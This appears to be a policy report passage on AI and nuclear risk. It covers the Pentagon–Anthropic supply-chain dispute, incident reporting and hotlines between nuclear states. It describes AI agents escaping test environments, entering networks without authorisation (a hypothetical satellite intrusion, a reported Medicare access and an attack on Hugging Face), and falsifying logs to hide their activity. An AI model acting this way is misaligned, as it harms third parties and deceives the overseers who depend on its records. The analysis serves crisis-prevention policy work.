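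In a March 2026 court declaration, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The claim rests on his own account. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, read it as describing an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But even such an offer would be of little use in a missile attack, because the call could use up much of the roughly ten minutes a warning crew has.

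Accounts also conflict about what an Anthropic executive said to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan account, cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the government offered evidence that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. Lin found that the administrative record did not show what the executive was questioning. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

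On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by hostile suppliers. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

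The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude.

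Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington court declined to pause the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts reached opposite final rulings.

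| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Court's view of why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

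The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the other words showed that Congress meant malicious acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, replied that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in the majority's view it manipulates how Claude works, even if its intentions are good.

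Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act required malice. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. The majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words point to different threats.

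The majority's reading is so broad that almost any developer of general-purpose models could qualify as a risk, because developers routinely train these models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary would then choose which developers to exclude. The reading also mixes limits set by a usage policy with limits trained into a model. The parties had disagreed over a usage policy that Anthropic could not enforce, but the court based its finding on how the company trained the model.

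Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government also abandoned its claim during the litigation that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The Washington judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited refusals that Anthropic had since fixed, including one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. A hidden flaw in a future model is a more realistic fear than a mid-operation shutdown, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

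The Pentagon's rules under the defence procurement law called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In the Washington case, the majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures required by the 2018 act but treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

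The exclusion remains in force for Pentagon systems and for contractors' work on Pentagon contracts, but it doesn't bar other agencies from using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

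### Other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The two reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei runs a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works. But if the layer can block requests, it is a technical restriction much like the ones the Washington court counted as manipulation. The Pentagon's acceptance of it would then suggest that officials objected less to restrictions than to a supplier making the final decision about them.

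Employees did not always share their employers' position. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The Institute for Security and Technology also filed in support, together with the former defence secretary Leon Panetta. The institute needs Pentagon officials and AI companies to attend the same meetings on nuclear command, and taking a side in court could make some officials warier of attending.

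The Chinese state has tried to settle the matter through its policy of civil-military fusion. A Chinese developer probably has less room than Anthropic to refuse a military use openly, and almost certainly less room to challenge the defence ministry in court. That gives the armed forces a more dependable supplier, but it may also make engineers reluctant to tell an officer that a model is unfit for a warning centre. Wehsener and colleagues considered the policy's success debatable, so Chinese companies may well resist in less visible ways, such as giving military work a low priority.

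American pressure gives Chinese companies another reason to keep such work quiet. The US government publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", which lose access to some contracts and financial assistance. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court found that the Pentagon had listed Hesai without proper notice, but it left the listing in place. Such secrecy makes it harder for other governments to learn which commercial models are entering China's command systems.

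### Who should decide

Elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for the use of force. A company can also change its rules when it gets a new owner or chief executive. Officers need to know that a tool they have trained with will work during an operation, and the Pentagon told the Washington court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. Having several suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would make matters worse, because an officer who combined their products would have to follow every list. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) he objects to a mission-critical supplier selling its product while reserving control over lawful military uses.

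The supplier's argument starts with knowledge the customer lacks. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that an officer may never have seen, and the model can be bad at a task even when the task is lawful. Makers of ordinary equipment such as cranes also set operating limits, and few people would call those limits a veto over the customer's work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials add that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also warn that such designations deprive the government of useful technology. The government itself seems to have felt some of that loss, since the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports in April, while the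 Pentagon was still fighting the company in court.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a supplier may walk away, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another one. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell its product for some lawful uses but not others, and whether the government may do more than switch suppliers. Lin's ruling is persuasive on the second point. A ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors did nothing to make a Pentagon system safer, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it.

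Legality is the wrong test for a system that might not work. A court can rule that the Pentagon may use a model to identify missile launches, but the ruling would not change how often the model mistakes sunlight for a missile. The comparison between Anthropic's restrictions and a crane's load limit also only partly holds. An engineer can calculate a crane's maximum load, but Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly a moral judgement, on which its engineers have no special authority. Its objection to autonomous warfare was easier to test, and trials could have partly settled it.

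### What this would mean for a nuclear system

Neither side's terms would do much about the nuclear dangers of AI. On a plain reading, they would apply to four possible uses as follows.

| Use | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's two restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A warning tool that alerts a crew | Permitted | Permitted |
| A model that recommends options to the president | Permitted | Permitted |
| Interceptors that fire at incoming missiles without human approval | Permitted if the Pentagon's own policy allows it | Unclear, because the weapon is autonomous but the target is a missile |
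| Automated nuclear launch | Contrary to Congress's declaration | Prohibited |

Both sets of terms allow a model to advise the president, a use that participants in the Washington roundtable thought could be extremely risky. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't address this risk, because a person still makes the decision, but the AI has shaped what that person believes.

A contract could deal with this more directly by requiring the supplier to list the functions for which it had tested the model and disclose the failures it knew about. The military would run its own trials, decide what result counts as a pass and agree not to move the model to a more sensitive function without new trials. Elected officials would still decide what the armed forces do, but they would have to hear the supplier's warning first. Part of this already exists for ordinary uses. The Pentagon and its cloud providers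 test every new Claude model before deployment, while Anthropic only answers questions and responds to feedback.

Such a contract would still leave the military dependent on its supplier. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which may be enough for an office assistant but is very short for a warning tool. At 20 exercises a day, a crew could run 3,600 trials of a replacement in 180 days. Even if the replacement never failed in those trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,200 by the 3/*n* rule. A second supplier's tool, tested in advance and kept ready, would solve much of this problem and make the military less dependent on either company. It would cost more, and it would help less if both models were trained on the same simulated attacks.

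A supplier probably couldn't switch off a warning tool in a crisis if the tool were installed the way Claude Gov is. Once a Claude model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. The supplier could still do harm more slowly, by refusing to provide a new model after a rival fields a new missile, or by withdrawing the engineers who understand a newly discovered flaw. The contract could require a fixed period of support after either side gives notice that it is ending the contract, and forbid the supplier to end that support during a nuclear alert.

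In 2026, however, the government broke off suddenly. The company had offered an orderly handover, but the president ordered agencies to stop using its tools at once, except those with a phase-out period. An order like that could remove a tool from a warning centre before the crew had practised working without it. A notice period would therefore have to bind the government as well, which is difficult because a president can ignore a contract, leaving only a legal dispute over damages. A more practical protection is for the crew to keep practising without the tool for as long as it is in service.

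Other nuclear-armed states can't rely on any of these terms. They would seldom see the contract for a nuclear system, and the two parties could rewrite it without telling anyone. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions within a few months of private negotiation. If one of them had concerned nuclear weapons, a rival government would have had no way of knowing.

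## Reporting AI and cyber incidents, and communicating in a crisis

A contract binds only the company and government that sign it, but the company's AI system can get into the networks of third parties that did not sign it. If one of those networks belongs to a nuclear-armed rival, the rival's armed forces may detect the intrusion before the company knows it has lost control of its model. Any explanation to the rival then has to pass through several organisations, each with reasons to delay it.

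### A hypothetical intrusion

In this invented case, a company in country A is training an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a commercial satellite operator in country B. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The AI company doesn't know that the operator, which mostly carries telephone calls and television, also relays data from B's missile-warning satellites.

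| Time | Who learns something | What they know | What slows or distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Nobody | Nothing yet | The company believes its test environment is sealed |
| Hour 6 | The operator, then B's military | An intruder from country A is mapping a network that carries missile warnings | They can see where the intruder came from, but not whether anyone sent it |
| Day 2 | The company | Its agent has entered a foreign satellite firm | Engineers want to be sure of the facts, and lawyers worry about liability |
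| Day 5 | A civilian agency in A | A company has reported an accident abroad | Staff without clearances can't find out what else the network does |
| Day 6 | A's military and intelligence services | The network supports B's early warning | They have to check whether they are running operations of their own there, and may want to keep the access |
| Day 7 | A's leaders | The whole story | Officials disagree about how much to admit |
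| Day 8 | B's leaders | A's explanation | Their own military gave them a different one a week ago |

B's military has good reason to suspect that A is preparing a first strike. A state planning one would want to disable its victim's early-warning system, and its hackers would start by mapping the network, as the agent did. If the agent altered any records, B would think an intruder was covering its tracks. A's silence would also be consistent with a planned attack.

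B might then disperse its mobile missiles. A's satellites could spot the movement within hours, days before A's generals heard about the company's report. The generals would see a rival preparing its nuclear forces for no apparent reason. Both militaries would be looking at real evidence, but only a few engineers would know how the crisis had started.

Outside a crisis, B would probably fix the vulnerability and complain. Nuclear-armed states constantly spy on each other's networks, and none has responded to an intrusion with a nuclear weapon. The danger is much greater if the agent arrives during a confrontation, when B's leaders already half expect an attack.

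### How slowly the news travelled in 2026

Eight days may be optimistic. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI said the access happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Because Australia is a US ally and the data were health statistics, the delay was mainly an embarrassment.

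The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, came to light faster, but Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. Agents built with OpenAI's models broke in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. False logs would be a serious problem in a nuclear case because a government might pass on a company's records as proof of an accident without knowing that an agent had edited them.

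In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. Neither this case, the Australian one nor the Hugging Face attack is known to have touched a nuclear system. The three cases show that a developer can be the last to know what its agents are doing. They can't show how long such discoveries usually take, because all three involve the same company and a developer that did not disclose its accidents would not appear in the record.

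### What a reporting scheme needs

A reporting scheme needs a rule for which incidents count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the United States and China to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, nobody would have to report the hypothetical intrusion, because it caused no damage. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover the intrusion, but also many trivial events.

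Governments could use both thresholds. Companies would report any unauthorised entry to their own government, which would warn the rival government only about serious cases. The company's threshold can't depend on a nuclear connection, because the company can't tell whether one exists. It has to depend on facts an engineer can check, such as whether the network belongs to a foreign government, a satellite operator or a power company.

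The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when the countdown starts. If a 72-hour limit had started when OpenAI became aware of the Medicare access, it would have started in August, at least six weeks after the event. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay, but closer monitoring of agents might have. Once a company knows about an incident, it should be able to file a short first report that may turn out to be wrong, and correct it later. Otherwise, it will spend most of the available time trying to be certain.

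Companies should report incidents to a single office that can be reached at any hour and has staff with security clearances. A company that has to choose among a civilian testing centre, the FBI and the Pentagon may lose a day deciding. The office also needs a classified channel to the people who know which networks serve a rival's nuclear forces. The company can then report which network its AI agent entered, and the government need not explain its interest in that network.

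How candid the first report is depends on the legal protection for the person making it. One model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. An AI scheme would need similar limits, so that a developer couldn't escape all responsibility for a reckless experiment by reporting it promptly.

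### Existing duties

Several laws already require reports of AI or cyber incidents, but lawmakers wrote them to address other dangers. The table compares these laws with the hypothetical case.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Would it cover the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Probably not, unless the agent had dangerously deceived its developer |
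| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Operators of American infrastructure, to the US cyber defence agency, CISA | 72 hours | No, because the victim is abroad |
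| Pentagon contract rules | Defence contractors, to the Pentagon | 72 hours | No, unless the incident affected the contractor's own defence systems or data |
| China's incident-reporting rules of November 2025 | Operators of Chinese networks, to regulators and the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Yes, if country B is China, but the victim does the reporting |

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Even so, if the satellite operator were Chinese and the developer Californian, the operator might have to tell its government within an hour, while the developer might have no duty to tell anyone. The EU's scheme comes closest to covering the case, but the report would go to Brussels, which isn't a party to the dispute and has no nuclear forces.

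Triolo concludes that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such reporting, officials may not know about an accident they need to discuss over a hotline between the capitals.

### What cyber-sharing bodies can contribute

Companies have long shared information about cyber attacks through other bodies. In the United States, many industries run an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where a bank, for example, can warn others about an attacker's methods within minutes. CISA brings companies and agencies together in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and the National Security Agency runs a similar centre for firms that supply the military. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

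These bodies work because their members mostly report as victims of a common enemy. A bank that describes an attack helps its competitors but admits little, and it can expect the same help in return. The developer in the hypothetical case would have to report that it caused the attack. It would get no comparable benefit, and its competitors could tell customers about the failure.

The sharing bodies could still help with detection. If the satellite operator belonged to an international network of this kind, it could send the intruder's traces to other members, and the developer might recognise its own agent on day 1 instead of day 2. But operators that carry nuclear warning data are the members least likely to share anything abroad.

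### Why companies hold back

A developer whose AI agent has broken into a foreign network may face lawsuits, a criminal investigation in the victim's country and difficult questions from investors. Its early information is also likely to be partly wrong, and a mistaken first report can later look like a lie. These are ordinary reasons to delay reporting, and some would be weaker if prosecutors and regulators guaranteed not to use the report itself as evidence.

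American companies can't be sure that such guarantees will last. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms that share information about threats, but Congress let it lapse in October 2025, then revived it in November for less than three months. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies another reason to doubt them.

The agency that receives a report may also use it in ways the company dislikes. A report that explains how an agent got into a network also shows others how to get in. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use some of these reports to hack foreign targets. The United States has the same conflict of interest, because the National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones.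 In the hypothetical case, the agency's officers might see a way into B's early-warning system as an intelligence success and ask that nobody tell B for a few days.

A law could limit that temptation by giving one senior official outside the intelligence services the power to decide when to warn a rival. Intelligence officers would object to losing valuable access, but in this case there is little left to protect because B found the intruder on the first day.

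### What nuclear hotlines do

The oldest nuclear hotline connects Washington and Moscow. After important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It carried written messages by teleprinter, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Text gives leaders time to think, leaves a record, and avoids the misunderstandings that can arise in a tense conversation through interpreters. The two sides have since moved to newer equipment, and operators exchange test messages around the clock.

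The hotline proved useful early on, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US carrier aircraft were on their way to investigate. The Soviet navy could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose, and without the message Moscow might have thought that the United States was entering the war. Johnson explained an ambiguous action while it was still happening, which country A fails to do in the hypothetical case.

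A less famous agreement fits the hypothetical even better. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Under such a rule, B, as the victim, would have to tell A at about hour 6 that someone was inside B's warning network, and A could start looking for the culprit two days before its own company noticed anything. China is not a party to the agreement.

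Washington and Moscow also set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement. Their staff have mostly exchanged routine notices, for example about missile launches and inspections. This regular use keeps the equipment working and the people at both ends familiar with the format. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for questions about worrying cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration did so in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the US election. Russia received the warning but did not admit to interfering.

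### CATALINK

Existing hotlines usually connect two capitals and depend on communications that a war or a large cyber attack could cut. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has proposed CATALINK to address both problems. The system would connect the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, and possibly others.

Under the proposal, each leader would have a simple device used only to send encrypted messages. Every participating government could inspect the device's hardware and software designs, so none would have to trust a rival's equipment. The messages would travel over a mesh, a network in which each station can pass a message to several others. If an attack destroyed one station or jammed one type of signal, the message would take another path. The device would also verify the sender, which would help against forged messages that imitate a leader's voice or style.

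*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published on IST's website, discusses the US–China incident line. The institute still lists CATALINK among its projects and describes CATALINK's purpose as "building a resilient global communications system", but no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted it. Governments may be reluctant to put an outside group's device next to a head of state, even if their experts can read all of its code.

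CATALINK would do little about most of the delays in the hypothetical case, since ordinary lines between A and B were working throughout. It would be more useful if B feared that the intruder had reached its normal communications and no longer trusted messages sent through them. It could also help pairs of nuclear-armed states that have no good line between them.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

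The United States and China agreed to create a line specifically for AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts. The American text describes the line as "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents".

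The two words apparently mean the same thing for now. The bigger problem is that neither text defines "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

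China has raised similar questions. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, said the two governments had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report. It quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the two sides had very little time in September, so they left the specific issues for November. Deciding how to respond to a failure to report is the hardest of these questions, because punishing a country for a late report would give it a reason to say nothing next time.

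Economic officials lead the US-China AI talks. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue in September, and preparations for the next, set for 27 November, went ahead as part of the trade talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the line as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents.

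The US and Chinese militaries are building a separate channel. China's foreign ministry said in September that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A joint working group first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed how to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

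An incident involving an AI agent in an early-warning network could fall under either arrangement. The Treasury might treat it as a company's accident while the Pentagon treated it as a military matter. Beijing could then receive two different accounts, or none if each department left it to the other to notify Beijing. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The governments could make this more likely by agreeing in advance to send the same report of any such incident through both channels.

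### Whether the rival would believe it

Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking. A government that had ordered an attack would also say it was an accident. A message of reassurance therefore has to contain something that an attacker would find hard or disadvantageous to fake.

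A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident can be more credible if it comes before the other side notices the intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country B's leaders think an intrusion by country A is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. If B discovers it and complains, A would call it an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of attacks, so that reply only reduces the chance of an attack from 50 to 40 per cent. Now suppose A reports the intrusion before B notices it. Perhaps 5 per cent of attackers would reveal a secret operation this way, while an honest government might report half of its accidents in time. The report would then reduce the chance of an attack from 50 to about 9 per cent.

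This is the main reason domestic reporting matters to nuclear stability. A can send the more convincing message only if its company notices the agent quickly and tells the government at once. Even an early message isn't conclusive, since an attacker who had already got what it wanted might send one as cover.

A can also offer details that B can check for itself, such as when the agent entered and left, which machines it touched and when the company shut it down. If the activity in B's network stopped at the reported shutdown time, B has evidence that doesn't depend on A's honesty. After the Hugging Face attack, A's investigators would be wise to confirm these details from records that the agent couldn't have altered, because one false entry could make the whole explanation look like a trick.

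But sharing these details would reveal sensitive information to both sides. B would learn how the agent got in and something about what A's best models can do, and A would learn where B's defences were weak. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which is sensible for a first exchange but may not be enough to convince an alarmed military commander.

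### When nobody answers

The strongest evidence against a new US–China hotline is the record of the existing ones. In August 2022 China suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the military hotline but have made little use of it since.

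Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the silence to the Chinese chain of command. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her as saying that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. An officer who picks up the phone risks saying something his superiors haven't approved.

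One response is to send written notices, so that the duty officer doesn't have to talk to the other side. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in an expert dialogue that proposed a military hotline for AI, suggests using the hotline to tell the other side that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A written notice needs no immediate answer. The duty officer only has to confirm receipt and pass the notice up, which gives the leadership time to decide how to respond. The two governments could agree on standard wording beforehand, so that nobody has to draft a notice during a crisis.

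Regular use should help too. IST argues in its paper's title that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Talks on safety at sea and in the air, which China also suspended in August 2022, resumed in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The talks survived the 20-month interruption, but they would not have been available if an accident had happened during it.

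These remedies help when a bureaucracy is slow to answer, but they do much less when a government deliberately cuts a line to show its anger. Some Chinese analysts also object that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. That objection is weaker for AI accidents, because neither side gains by letting its companies' agents get into the other's warning systems. The two governments could therefore promise to keep the AI line open even when they suspend other military contacts. A government might still break that promise in a crisis, but it would be harder to present doing so as routine diplomatic protest.

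The side that causes an incident can also fail to communicate. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile that came down in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India hadn't used it to report the launch, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan's forces had tracked the missile and did not retaliate. A government may prefer to delay explaining an embarrassing accident and hope that its rival stays calm, and an AI company has the same temptation to delay telling its government about an incident.

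## Talks and agreements between nuclear-armed states

Governments can more easily believe each other's messages in a crisis if they have already agreed what their AI systems may not do. Nuclear-armed states have begun to discuss such limits, but AI experts and the people who control nuclear weapons seldom attend the same talks.

Diplomats sort these talks by who takes part. Government officials meet in Track 1 talks, the only kind in which states can make commitments. Outside experts meet in Track 2 talks, and officials and experts meet together in Track 1.5 talks.

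### How an idea reaches a government

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to detect secret underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The two governments then failed to agree on how many inspections should accompany the stations, and their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Historians can use documents to trace the idea from the conference to the leaders and see where officials stopped it.

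The main Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security is less well documented. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Brookings proposed the dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funds it. The experts had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

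Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared that each country would build up military AI in response to the other, with no way to explain its intentions. He also thought that rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then extended to other states, and that rules for AI might develop the same way. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, so at least one participant in these talks has had direct access to the developers.

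The U.S. and Chinese experts began with risks and possible rules, including how AI should identify targets and comply with international law. They soon found that they lacked shared definitions, so each team wrote its own glossary of AI terms, and the two sides published them together in August 2024. Negotiators can use the glossaries to see where the same word means different things in Washington and Beijing, without having to agree on one definition. The work is slow, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) records nine additions in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

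Ideas then have to reach officials. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, says that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders to do that work. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he adds that governments keep "total deniability" because they can adopt all of a proposal, part of it or none. Former officials pass on many of these ideas because they know which office might use them.

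Because governments can disown unofficial talks, participants can safely explore concessions that no serving diplomat could suggest. For the same reason, if a government adopts one of these ideas, outsiders may never learn where it came from.

### Did the dialogue lead to the Biden–Xi statement?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of the Track 2 dialogue laid the groundwork for this, but gives no evidence. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation to the dialogue, made a more modest claim at the public event, saying that the experts had found they agreed on the aim and that the two presidents had later "endorsed this principle".

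The order of events supports the modest version better.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins | Experts could discuss the idea long before the leaders did |
| July 2022 | The United States, Britain and France promise human control in a paper for the NPT conference | Washington already had the policy |
| October 2022 | The US Nuclear Posture Review repeats the promise | The same |
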